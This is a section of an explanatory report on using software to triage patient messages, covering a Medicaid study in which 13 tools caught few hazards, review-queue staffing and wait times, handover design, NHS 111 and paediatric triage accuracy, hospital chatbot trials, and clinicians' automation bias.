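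## Checking the rule on real messages and staffing the review queue

A rule like the clinic's helps only if the software scores urgent messages higher than the rest. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 tools could do this on 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. The tools did so badly that a safe threshold would send most messages to staff. The hours staff need to read them and the time a patient in danger waits in the queue then matter as much as the threshold.

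### Thirteen tools and 2,000 text messages

The messages came from 1,679 patients of a care network in Virginia, Washington and Ohio, who sent them between January 2023 and November 2025. The researchers left out purely administrative requests. Three physicians read each message separately, without seeing any software's output, and judged whether it described a hazard, such as a mental health crisis, a pregnancy complication or a child's overdose. Majority vote settled most disagreements, and a senior physician settled the rest. The physicians found hazards in 165 messages (8.25%).

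Each tool received one message at a time and had to flag it or leave it. The researchers trained the classifiers on 570 other messages, set the thresholds on a further 710, and froze them before the test. Three of the tools were part of the network's own decision support system. One of these, the controller, had learned from past cases, with missed hazards penalized 25 times as heavily as false alarms. The researchers ran it at two settings. They prompted the language models to put safety first and escalate when in doubt. In a second version, they also gave each model eight similar messages with the physicians' labels.

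| Tool | Hazards caught (of 165) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 160 | 0.970 | 0.093 |
| Network's controller, reward setting | 154 | 0.933 | 0.088 |
| Network's action recommender | 70 | 0.424 | 0.802 |
| XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees | 70 | 0.424 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 0.321 | 0.863 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 0.297 | 0.871 |
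| GPT-5.5 with examples | 43 | 0.261 | 0.888 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with examples | 36 | 0.218 | 0.918 |
| Network's hazard-category classifier | 11 | 0.067 | 0.972 |
| Fixed keyword rules | 10 | 0.061 | 0.983 |
| Network's controller, sensitivity setting | 4 | 0.024 | 0.997 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with examples | 4 | 0.024 | 0.980 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0.018 | 0.995 |

If a tool flagged messages at random, its sensitivity and specificity would add up to about 1. The sum is 1.06 for the logistic regression, which caught 97% of the hazards mainly because it flagged 91% of all messages. The sum is 1.18 for GPT-5.5 and 1.23 for the action recommender. The trained classifiers scored a hazardous message higher than a harmless one only 56% to 61% of the time. Language models did so 95% to 99% of the time on the written cases of Yamin and colleagues.

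The target for tools working without a clinician was 0.80 on both measures. Basu and colleagues based it on the trial of a program for diabetic eye disease, the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised. No tool reached the target at any threshold. Neither did any of 217 ways of pooling the tools' votes, or any of 156 pairings in which both tools had to flag a message. The best balanced result, 0.685 and 0.575, came from flagging a message whenever at least three of the 13 tools did.

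The labelled examples helped the language models on 41 cases that physicians had written for comparison. GPT-5.5's sensitivity rose from 0.852 to 1.000 on those cases but fell from 0.321 to 0.261 on the real messages. Basu and colleagues suggest that real messages contain too much slang, abbreviation and unstated context for the examples to help. Their own counts support this only for slang, which was three times as common in the real messages as in the physicians' cases. Abbreviations and unstated context were rarer in the real messages.

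The fixed rules caught only ten hazards, which is a reason not to rely on a red-flag list alone. Jha and colleagues' chatbot, which used such a list, did far better on written cases, but those cases described symptoms more plainly than many patients do. A red-flag list is still worth including because it is cheap to run and raises few false alarms.

### Two workflows with a clinician

The researchers also looked for settings that would catch at least 80% of hazards, regardless of false alarms, if a clinician reviewed every flagged message. Two workflows met this looser target. The first-stage screen runs the logistic regression at a stricter threshold, with a sensitivity of 0.855 and a specificity of 0.282. In the agreement workflow, a clinician reviews any message that two or more of the 13 tools flag, which gives a sensitivity of 0.939.

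The table compares both with a nurse who reads every message. The rows on random selection and cleared messages are calculated from the published counts.

| Per 1,000 messages | First-stage screen | Two or more tools flag | Read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in the queue | 729 | 878 | 1,000 |
| Hazards in the queue | 70.5 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Share of the queue that is hazardous | 9.7% | 8.8% | 8.25% |
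| Hazards in a random queue of the same size | 60 | 72 | 82.5 |
| Messages cleared without a person | 271 | 122 | 0 |
| Hazards among the cleared messages | 12 (4.4%) | 5 (4.1%) | 0 |

A nurse who reviewed 729 randomly chosen messages would find about 60 hazards, compared with 70 or 71 using the screen. The agreement workflow finds about five more hazards than random selection would. Hazards are only slightly more common in either queue than in the whole inbox.

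Coverage is only 27% in one workflow and 12% in the other, and about one in 24 of the cleared messages is a hazard, so it is a stretch to call either scheme deferral. The clinic's rule would defer any message with a risk above 1.6%. The cleared messages have a risk of about 4%, so the rule would send them to a nurse too, leaving the software nothing to decide. The screen avoids about 23 reviews for each hazard it misses, but the clinic had judged a missed emergency to be as bad as 100 reviews. These workflows are better described as human triage with a small filter in front. A buyer should ask any supplier who promises deferral for the coverage and the hazard rate among cleared messages.

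### Weak points in the study

The figures for the first-stage screen probably overstate how well it works. Basu and colleagues write that they did not use the test messages to choose any threshold, but the 0.855 setting appears to come from searching every threshold on those same messages. At its frozen threshold, the same classifier flagged 913 of every 1,000 messages. A frozen threshold can also perform badly on new data. The researchers had tuned the controller's sensitivity setting to catch nearly every hazard, but it caught four of 165. A clinic that sets a threshold once and never adjusts it could see the same failure.

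The paper recommends the network's controller, or a classifier tuned in the same way, as the first stage, but the data give little reason to choose the controller. At its reward setting it flagged 914 messages per 1,000 and caught 154 hazards, while random flagging at that rate would have caught about 151. The paper's listed affiliations include Waymark, a company that provides care to Medicaid patients, and the network employed the physicians who labelled the messages. Any bias from these ties would more likely favour the network's software than count against it, so the ties cast little doubt on the main negative result.

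The comparison between tools is uneven because the classifiers had learned from the network's own messages, while the language models had a single prompt and at most eight examples. The language models also answered only yes or no, so nobody knows how many hazards they would have caught at a lower threshold. GPT-5.5 might perform better if asked for a probability instead. None of the tools could ask the patient a question.

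The three physicians who labeled the messages agreed closely on which were hazards (kappa 0.82), so the text must have contained enough information to identify them. It is therefore odd that a leading language model told to err on the side of escalation found 2% of the hazards. Perhaps the physicians shared a local idea of what counts as a hazard that was missing from the prompt. Their labels also record medical opinion, not what happened to the patients. Linking the messages to later hospital visits would show whether the models had missed sick people or only disagreed with the physicians.

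Newer models have appeared since, but a better score on written cases would not show that they had solved this problem. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* tested 20 models on 900 written cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model that caught three of the 165 hazards, was too small to be meaningful. The test's reference answers are also AI-written, which further weakens the comparison.

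The results also may not apply to an ordinary family practice, because the patients averaged four emergency department visits a year, roughly four times the national rate for adults on Medicaid.

### When two models agree

Agreement between two models might still be trustworthy for some kinds of message. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, using 300 questions from a public medical website. Each question had one correct disposition out of four, ranging from self-care to emergency care. If two models chose the same disposition, the system accepted it. Otherwise, a person decided.

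Across five pairs of small or inexpensive models, 32% to 43% of the questions went to a person. For the remaining questions, reliability depended almost entirely on the disposition.

| Disposition on which both models agreed | Share correct, across the five pairs |
|---|---|
| Self-care | 91% to 98% |
| Routine appointment | 54% to 63% |
| Clinician review within 24 to 48 hours | 24% to 27% |
| Emergency care | 45% to 56% |

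When two models agree that a question needs only self-care, that agreement could justify a trial of automatic replies with regular checks, as Zhou and Li suggest. The trial would cover between 47 and 75 of the 300 questions, depending on which models are paired. When both models recommended that a clinician look within two days, they were wrong about three times in four, so that agreement is useful only for flagging the question for a nurse.

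Even the self-care result is uncertain, partly because the set contained only 26 emergencies. The four best model configurations never rated any of these two or more levels too low, but zero errors in 26 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the initial labels, and two researchers changed 38% of them. No clinician settled the final labels. In the Medicaid messages, agreement between the tools did not guarantee that a message was safe either, since 4.1% of the messages that at least 12 of the 13 tools left unflagged were hazards.

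Zhou and Li report large gains from sending disagreements to a person, but they assume that the person is always right and call the result an upper bound. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, for example, the accepted answers were right 56% of the time. Perfect reviewers would bring the whole system's accuracy to about 75%, while reviewers who were right 80% of the time would bring it to about 66%.

The sensitivities of the two Medicaid workflows are also calculated as if every hazard that enters the queue is caught. If nurses overlook 5% of the hazards they read, the screen's sensitivity falls from 0.855 to 0.81. If they overlook 20%, it falls to 0.68, well below the target of 0.80.

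### From alerts to staff hours

Basu and colleagues counted alerts but did not measure staff time, so a clinic has to supply its own estimate of minutes per message, and published figures vary. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the 7% saving is about 20 seconds, which implies that an average reply takes nearly five minutes. *How patient portal message volume drives physician burnout* (2026), a column on the physicians' website KevinMD, says a careful answer to a two-sentence message can take up to ten minutes because the clinician has to check the patient's record. A nurse who only decides how urgent a message is may need less time.

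| Staff hours per 1,000 messages | 3 minutes each | 5 minutes each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage screen | 36 | 61 | 122 |
| Two or more tools flag | 44 | 73 | 146 |
| Read everything | 50 | 83 | 167 |

At five minutes each, the agreement workflow saves ten hours per 1,000 messages and loses five hazards.

A narrower task can produce a far shorter queue. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) describe a detector for messages about suicide, self-harm or violence at an American mental health company in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health*. A keyword filter discards about 90% of messages, and a classifier scores the rest. In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, and about one in 200 was a crisis. The detector raised roughly eight alerts per 1,000 messages, and two thirds of the alerts were real crises. Specialists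 saw the flagged messages within 8 to 13 minutes on a typical day, compared with an average of more than nine hours before.

The reported sensitivity was 0.975, but the paper's counts conflict. In one table, the keyword filter discarded 28 real crises, while the error analysis lists four. If 28 is right, the sensitivity was closer to 0.93. Staff still read the messages that the detector didn't flag, so they saw missed crises, but later. People in crisis often use recognisable words, while patients with a slow bleed or a failing kidney usually don't, which probably explains much of the difference from the Medicaid results.

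### When messages arrive faster than staff can read them

Suppose a service receives 200 clinical messages a day, its patients resemble those in the Medicaid study, and two nurses each spend seven hours a day on review. At five minutes per message, they can review 168 messages a day. The first-stage screen sends them about 146, which takes 87% of their review time.

The unused 13% of reviewer capacity keeps the wait short. If messages arrive at random through the working day and review times vary a lot, the average wait with two reviewers is about s × u² / (1 − u²), where s is the average review time and u is the share of capacity in use.

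| Capacity in use | Average wait before a nurse opens the message |
|---|---|
| 70% | 5 minutes |
| 87% | 15 minutes |
| 95% | 46 minutes |
| 98% | 2 hours |

Above 100% there is no stable average, because the backlog grows every day. The agreement workflow would send the nurses about 176 messages a day, eight more than they can read. After 20 working days, about 150 messages would be waiting, nearly a day's work. If the nurses tried to read all 200, the backlog would reach 640 in the same period, and a new message would wait nearly four working days.

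About 53 of those 640 messages would be hazards, and the patients who sent them would face delays. Using the screen over the same 20 days would have cleared about 48 hazards that nobody would ever read. The service could avoid most of these delays and missed hazards by paying for another 3.5 hours of nursing a day, which would bring the load to 95% without any filter.

The nurses' spare capacity also shrinks as message volume grows. AJMC (2026), an American journal of managed care, reports that messages rose from 0.99 to 2.50 per active patient per year between 2020 and 2025, or about 20% a year. At that rate, two nurses working at 87% of capacity would reach full capacity in about nine months. DIHI, Duke University's institute for health innovation, reports that the endocrinology division gave all incoming messages to a team of triage nurses to protect the doctors' inboxes. The nurses had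 to read every message, which led to backlogs and late replies.

Average response times for staffed hours also leave out nights and weekends. *Implementing UK Oncology Nursing Society–Informed Digital Symptom Triage With Episode-Based Review* followed cancer patients in England who reported symptoms through an app. On weekdays between nine and five, patients sent 69 red alerts. The median time to a clinical response was 47 minutes and the longest was six hours. Three patients waited more than two hours because staff were busy with other patients. Those staffed hours make up 40 of the week's 168, and an alert sent just after five on a Friday would wait about 64 hours if nobody covered the weekend.

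Where an alert appears also affects whether staff see it in time. In *A Pilot Study of Integrated Digital Tools at a School-Based Health Center*, alerts about students' answers went to staff by email instead of into the clinic's record system. Staff often read them at the end of the day, after the students had left.

### False alarms and tired reviewers

People who see mostly false alarms begin to skim or dismiss them, a problem called alert fatigue. A nurse reviewing the first-stage screen's queue would see about nine harmless messages for every hazard, all with the same flag. When 73% or 88% of messages are flagged, the nurse learns almost nothing from the flag, and it may be better not to show it.

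Little direct evidence exists on fatigue in message triage. Basu and colleagues had physicians label messages for a study but did not measure whether their attention slipped late in a long queue. Two other reports suggest how reviewers work under pressure. The medical reference service epocrates describes shared inboxes where a nurse or medical assistant decides "in seconds" what to do with a message, with little clinical context. Medical Economics reports that, across 3.6 million messages to primary care clinicians in Massachusetts, patients who began with the clinician's last name got a reply from that clinician 38.7% of the time, compared with 25.7% for those who used no greeting. People who write formally may differ in other ways, but part of the gap could come from readers judging quickly by style.

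Researchers quoted by TechTarget estimated that reading a patient's message along with an AI-drafted reply takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. An alert with three paragraphs of reasoning might slow staff in a similar way, so a short quote of the phrase that triggered the alert is probably better.

A clinic can measure nurses' fatigue by adding old messages with known hazards to the queue at different times of day. If nurses catch 95% of the hazards in the morning and 80% at four in the afternoon, the clinic needs shorter shifts or fewer alerts. The test messages need a clear mark in the record so that nobody calls a patient about an old complaint.

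### Reading the most urgent messages first

Software can be good enough to sort messages even if it is too weak to clear them. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, points out that a service with limited capacity always sorts its patients somehow, and without a deliberate method it favours those who arrived first or were most insistent. Apathy, Hicks and colleagues (2024), in *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*, watched 11 primary care clinicians at work. Most looked first at a section for urgent items, to which patients could not write directly. Six said they did no further sorting. They had to answer every message eventually, so they worked through the list from one end.

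The Medicaid study contains the material for a better order, because the number of tools that flagged a message tracked the risk.

| Tools that flagged the message | Messages | Hazards | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 13 | 120 | 30 | 25.0% |
| 4 to 6 | 386 | 49 | 12.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 1,250 | 76 | 6.1% |
| 0 or 1 | 244 | 10 | 4.1% |

On a Monday morning with 200 messages waiting, the top two groups would contain about 51 of them and 8 of the 16 or 17 hazards. Two nurses could read those 51 in a little over two hours. If they read in order of arrival instead, the first 51 messages would contain about four hazards. The gain is modest because the other half of the hazards would still wait behind the top groups, but it doesn't require leaving any messages unread. The paper's table proposes automatic escalation for the top group, but three quarters of those messages were harmless, so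 a nurse should read them before they are escalated.

A system can also compare messages with each other. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026), the software takes two messages at a time, decides which one a clinician should read first, and ranks each message by how often it is chosen. This method needs no threshold. Comparing every pair takes 19,900 decisions for 200 messages but only 190 for 20, so the method suits a short queue.

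Permanente Medicine's *How an AI powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top* reports that a tool in use in Southern California cut the time before clinicians read the most urgent messages from 22 hours to 5. The tool classified 81% of messages correctly, compared with 44% for the older system, but these figures measure overall accuracy, not sensitivity. The group found no financial return. One of its doctors gives the example of a patient who writes that they can't move an arm. This could be a sign of a stroke, for which five hours is much too long to wait, so sorting does not replace the automatic emergency warning.

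Sorting by subject can also shorten the queue. Fierce Healthcare's *Kaiser Permanente uses AI to redirect 'simple' patient messages from physician inboxes* describes a system that labels messages and sends them to a regional team of medical assistants, pharmacists and doctors. The team resolved 31.9% of 4.7 million messages before they reached the patient's own physician. *Natural language processing (NLP) model sped up patient message management* (Xi, 2025) summarises a controlled comparison in which labelling also shortened the time to the first action and to the end of the conversation. Part of the work moves to other staff, so a service has to count their hours too.

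A sorted queue creates a new danger for patients at the bottom, whose messages staff may never open if new ones keep arriving above them. In the Medicaid data, 4.1% of the lowest group were hazards. The developers of PortalPal, a tool described in Dartmouth's *AI helps streamline patient portal messages* (2025), plan to flag low-priority messages that stay unopened for too long. A service could move any message left unopened for four working hours to the top, whatever its rank. This works only while staff keep up, because in an overloaded queue most messages soon pass the limit and the nurses are back to reading them in order of arrival.

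## Handing the patient over to staff

Deferral protects a patient only if somebody takes over the case and judges it well. A message can get stuck between the software and the staff, and the nurse who reads it may be no better than the software at recognising the emergency.

### Who takes over, and what they may decide

On England's NHS 111 line, patients first speak to a call handler without clinical training, who asks questions from the NHS Pathways software. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 24% of calls then go straight to emergency care, 8% go to a family doctor, dentist or pharmacy, and 15% end with self-care advice. Roughly half go to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically calls the patient back and decides again what care they need.

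A clinic that defers messages to several kinds of staff needs to write down a similar division. The imaginary messaging service from the hazard log might use this one.

| Staff | May decide | Must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | Appointment times and directions; may call an ambulance for any red flag | Every other question about symptoms |
| Call handler | The disposition that the scripted questions lead to, or a more urgent one | Any case that seems less urgent than the script suggests |
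| Nurse | Higher or lower urgency, self-care advice, choice of service | Cases that need a diagnosis or a prescription |
| Doctor | All of the above, plus diagnosis, tests and treatment | Cases that need a specialist or a hospital |

Everyone listed in the table may raise a patient's urgency, but only nurses and doctors may lower it. Luo and Lu argue that an institution's policy should explicitly guarantee nurses the right to override the software. Otherwise, they write, a nurse who challenges a recommendation may look obstructive instead of responsible.

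### The handover, step by step

For example, a patient writes that they are throwing up. The system asks about long-term illness, and the patient answers that they have diabetes. The estimated risk rises to 0.21, which is within the clinic's range for review, so the system defers to staff.

The chatbot should first tell the patient who will reply, by when, and what to do if things get worse. "We have forwarded your request" leaves out all three. A better message would say that a nurse will call by 9:25 p.m., and that the patient should call an ambulance at once if they become drowsy, confused or short of breath.

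The conversation then has to stay open. When the Kenyan agent requested clinician review, it sent users back to a menu, where nobody read what they wrote next. If this patient adds ten minutes later that they are breathing fast, the system must check the new message for red flags and attach it to the case.

Meanwhile the nurse receives a note.

| Part of the note | Entry |
|---|---|
| Timeline | Ate takeaway food at 1 p.m.; vomiting since 4 p.m., five times; first message at 9:02 p.m. |
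| Red flags | Vomiting in a patient with diabetes |
| Patient answered no | Fainting, blood in the vomit |
| Not asked or not answered | Last insulin dose, blood sugar, breathing, stomach pain |
| Reason for deferral | Risk too high to clear without a clinician |
| Person responsible | Nurse Okoro, accepted at 9:10 p.m. |
| Deadline | Speak to the patient by 9:25 p.m. |

The third and fourth rows need to be separate. The telephone triage system ALLMTS counted anything missing from a note as a "no", and a nurse reading a summary that did the same could believe the patient had denied missing an insulin dose. Separate rows let the nurse see what to ask first. The original messages should be one click away, because a summary written by a language model can contain mistakes.

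One named person has to accept the case. Otherwise, each member of the team may assume that a colleague has it. Until someone accepts the case, whoever leads the shift remains responsible for it. Research offers little guidance on this. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports and found none that evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error. It also warns that having a nurse at the end of a workflow does not prove that the review was informed, timely or independent.

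The clinic's weights can help set the deadline. At a 0.21 risk of an emergency, the expected loss is 3.95 for sending the patient straight to an emergency department and about 2.45 for a prompt review. Review is the better choice only if the wait adds less than about 7 to the loss for a patient who has an emergency, on a scale where a missed emergency counts as 100. Clinicians have to judge how many minutes that is. When the deadline passes, the system should alert the shift leader. If nobody responds within a few more minutes, it should tell the patient to go to the emergency department.

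If a patient stops answering after a red flag, staff should treat the silence as a possible sign of deterioration. They should phone the patient, then an emergency contact, and then, if they suspect immediate danger, ask the ambulance service to check. They can only do this if the system collected a phone number and a location early in the conversation.

The system should also check the staff rota before telling a patient that someone will call. If no one is on duty, it should immediately recommend the more urgent level of care and keep the case open, so that someone phones in the morning to check whether the patient sought it.

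Before closing the case, the nurse tells the patient which symptoms would require a change of plan and where to go if they appear. Clinicians call this safety-netting. Sexton and colleagues recommend advice specific to the patient's symptoms, but note that there is little evidence on how patients experience or follow it.

### How accurate England's two steps are

NHS 111 already works much like a system with deferral, because its software-based first stage passes half its cases to a clinician. Sexton and colleagues measured both stages on 98,946 calls to three urgent care providers in north-west England between April 2019 and October 2020. Each patient had spoken to a call handler and then to one of 253 clinicians, who used a different triage program. The researchers linked the calls to hospital records for the next 24 hours. The table gives their published counts as rates per 1,000 calls.

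| Per 1,000 calls | Call handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Patients judged to need care within two hours | 712 | 202 |
| Of these, went to an emergency department | 148 (21%) | 93 (46%) |
| Of these, admitted to hospital | 66 (9%) | 36 (18%) |
| Admitted after a less urgent judgement | 14 | 44 |

Call handlers assigned most patients a high urgency, and clinicians then lowered it for many of them. In earlier work on the same calls, Sexton and colleagues found that clinicians had downgraded 74% and upgraded about 12%. The researchers advise against using call handlers alone, because without the clinicians' reassessment many more patients would have had to be seen within two hours.

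The last row of the table shows the downside of the reclassification. Most of those 44 patients still received an urgent disposition, because clinicians rated 81.5% of all admitted patients as needing care within six hours, compared with 94.1% for call handlers. The difference was larger among the sickest patients. Of the 3,003 callers whom emergency department staff classed as needing immediate or very urgent care, call handlers had asked for care within an hour for 53%, and clinicians for 23%.

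Sexton and colleagues counted a call as potential under-triage if the clinician chose a disposition less urgent than six hours and the patient was then admitted, or was classed as very urgent on arrival. That happened in 1,725 calls, or 1.7%. Like the other under-triage rates, this one depends heavily on the denominator. Of the patients who were admitted, 18.6% had been given a non-urgent disposition. Not all of these calls were mistakes. Some patients got worse after the call, some went to hospital because the clinician had told them to go if they got worse, and 63% of the admitted group went home within a day.

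Two features of the data complicate the comparison between the stages. The clinician spoke to the patient last, so whether the patient went to the emergency department depended partly on whether they followed the clinician's advice, which makes the clinicians' figures look better. The data also include only calls that reached a clinician, so they omit patients whom a call handler wrongly told to look after themselves. An earlier study that the researchers cite found that 11% of callers given self-care advice went to an emergency department within 48 hours.

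Clinicians varied widely in how often they potentially under-triaged patients, as measured by admissions. After adjusting for the patients' symptoms, age and other factors, a clinician near the top of the range had about 16 times the odds of one near the bottom. If a typical clinician under-triaged 1.5% of calls, that range would run from about 0.4% to 6%. One provider had 5.6 times the odds of another, although all three providers employed a similar mix of staff. The odds were also higher for calls between midnight and 6 a.m. and for calls shorter than five minutes, possibly because clinicians skipped questions in the short ones. A deferral rule that assumes one error rate for "nurses" averages over people who perform very differently, so a clinic using such a rule should regularly check a sample of the cases that each clinician downgraded.

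### Nurses and children in Istanbul

*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared the urgency levels that nurses and paediatric specialists gave 1,505 children at a children's emergency department in Istanbul. Both groups used the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurses had at least two years' experience and had trained on the scale. The specialists assessed each child within half an hour of arrival, without seeing the nurse's score.

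Nurses chose the same triage level as the physician for 53.1% of the children. The paper reports that they under-triaged 34.5% and over-triaged 12.4%, but its table comparing nurses' levels with physicians' levels shows 411 children under-triaged (27%) and 295 over-triaged (20%), so the 34.5% figure may be too high. Most of the errors were by one level.

The figures for the most urgent children are consistent throughout the paper. Physicians placed 129 children at level 2 and none at level 1. Nurses recognised 48 of the 129, but placed 62 at level 3 and 19 at level 4. They did better with children who had a chronic illness, recognising 22 of 37, compared with 26 of the other 92. Perhaps a known illness prompted them to look more carefully.

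A physician's judgement is an imperfect standard. Aygun and colleagues did not test whether two physicians would have agreed, and the physicians worked under less time pressure than the nurses. Just over half of the 129 level 2 children went home without being admitted, but 60 needed a hospital bed.

These error rates would greatly narrow the clinic's range for nurse review. The deferral rule assumed that nurses miss 5% of emergencies, which gave a range from 0.016 to 0.37. If nurses miss 63% and raise almost no false alarms, the range shrinks to between about 0.027 and 0.059, and the system should send anyone above it directly to emergency care. That includes the vomiting patient with diabetes, at 0.21, who would have waited for a nurse under the original rule.

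The researchers also gave two language models a typed summary of each child, including vital signs. GPT-4o recognised 107 of the 129 urgent children. Grok 3 recognised 126, but only 37% of its urgent labels were correct. Staff had measured the vital signs, so the results do not apply to a parent typing at home, but they suggest that software could give a useful second opinion on a nurse's decision.

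### A chatbot at the reception desk

*Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (Wan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the first of two large hospital trials in China. The trial tested a chatbot that answered patients' questions at outpatient reception and passed doubtful replies to a nurse. The researchers built it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. They recorded more than 35,000 conversations at ten reception sites and extracted local facts from them, such as where each department is and when it opens. The trial took place at a hospital in Wuhan, according to Yale Scientific.

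The system described in *From general to specific* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2024) checked each reply in three ways. One program compared the reply with phrases that signal uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure". A second language model, GPT-4, judged whether the reply was helpful, logical and safe. The third check compared it with the hospital's own information. If a reply failed, a nurse reviewed it before the patient saw it.

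The researchers randomly assigned patients to nurses working with the chatbot or to nurses alone, and analysed 2,164 cases. Raters scored the replies from 1 to 5.

| | Nurses with chatbot (1,080) | Nurses alone (1,084) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient had to repeat a question | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Conversation showed negative emotion | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Completeness | 4.37 | 3.42 |
| Empathy | 4.14 | 3.27 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.18 | 4.23 |
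| Safety | 4.03 | 4.00 |

The chatbot's answers were fuller and friendlier, but no more accurate or safe. For questions about which department to visit, the safety scores were 3.85 with the chatbot and 3.92 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The alert system caught 34 of 40 risky replies, missed six, and raised two false alarms (calculated from its published accuracy figures). Nurses therefore had to check only 36 of 1,080 replies, a much lighter load than in the Medicaid study, partly because many of the questions were about invoices or directions.

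One published example shows what a good receptionist adds. A parent reported that a child with a cough was now wheezing and suddenly finding it hard to breathe. The nurse sent them straight to the emergency department, gave directions, and promised to alert the staff there. The chatbot suggested taking the lift or stairs to the children's department on the third floor, and mentioned the emergency department only afterwards. Raters gave the nurse's answer 5 for safety and the chatbot's 1.

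The trial measured what the chatbot adds to nurses' work. No group used the chatbot without nurses, so the trial cannot show how much harm the nurses' reviews prevented. "Safety" was a rating of the text, and Wan and colleagues did not report whether patients reached the right department in time or came to harm.

### PreA, with and without staff support

The second trial did include a chatbot without staff. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, which runs on GPT-4o mini, interviews patients before they see a specialist, and writes a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Between February and April 2025, the researchers recruited patients in the waiting rooms of two hospitals in western China and randomly assigned them to use PreA alone, use it with staff support, or not use it. They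 analysed 2,069 patients, about 690 per group, who saw 111 specialists in 24 disciplines.

Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after PreA alone, 3.17 minutes after PreA with support and 4.41 minutes in the control group, which did not use PreA. Specialists rated the report's helpfulness at 3.69 out of 5 with PreA alone and 1.73 in the control group. Patients rated ease of communication at 3.99 with PreA alone and 3.44 in the control group. None of these measures differed significantly between the two PreA groups.

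Tao and colleagues conclude that the chatbot can operate autonomously. The support came from a medical assistant, who guided patients through the chat, told them that it worked like the messaging app WeChat, and offered technical help. The assistant did not review PreA's medical conclusions. The comparison therefore shows that these patients could use the chatbot without help, which is useful because an assistant's time costs money, but it does not measure the value of a nurse who checks for emergencies. PreA also did not decide who needed care or where, because every patient in the trial already had a particular doctor to see and went on to see a specialist.

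Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, points out other weaknesses and considers the most serious to be that two of the three main outcomes were ratings by people who knew, or could easily tell, whether the patient had used PreA. The specialists in the control group received only the patient's age and sex, so almost any real report would have seemed more useful. The reduction in consultation time leaves out the roughly three and a half minutes patients spent with PreA, so their total time rose. Basu adds that the trial did not measure repeat visits, adverse events or diagnostic accuracy against a reference standard. Consultations could therefore have been 76 seconds shorter because they were more efficient or because doctors missed something.

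The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each PreA report, which may be the most useful number for handover design. A nurse with a full queue is unlikely to spend much longer on a handover note, so the red flags and unanswered questions belong at the top.

### When staff follow the software's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. A simple measure is how often people change a correct first judgement to a wrong one after seeing the system's output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes this measure from an earlier review.

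Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested how an AI model's diagnostic predictions affect hospital clinicians, and what happens when the model defers to them. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine American states and gave each nine written cases, based on real patients who were in hospital because they could not breathe properly. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and each calls for a different drug. The clinicians treated the first three cases alone. For the other six, 125 saw all of the model's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones.

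On decisions where the model tended to be wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions. The deferral message restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians who saw it withheld necessary treatment more often than clinicians working without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They did this even though each had ticked a box confirming that, when the model deferred, it might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition.

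Perhaps some of the clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. In patient routing, the same reaction would cause under-triage in the cases the software was unsure about. The note to Nurse Okoro therefore includes a reason for the deferral, "risk too high to clear without a clinician". Jabbour and colleagues did not test wording of this kind. Their result also casts doubt on simulations like the one for CoDoC, which assume that clinicians judge a deferred case as they would any other. A clinic should measure its nurses' error rate on cases that the software has deferred.

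The effect can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

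Some evidence also suggests that the problem is smaller in ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found signs of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own jobs, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. But the radiologists and the hospital clinicians were also experts doing familiar tasks, so expertise alone is not enough protection.

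PreA's developers looked for automation bias by training a program to distinguish notes by doctors who had seen the chatbot's report from notes by doctors who had not. The program did little better than chance. Basu considers this weak evidence because nobody recorded which of the chatbot's diagnoses the doctors accepted, changed or rejected. Many of the notes were also incomplete.

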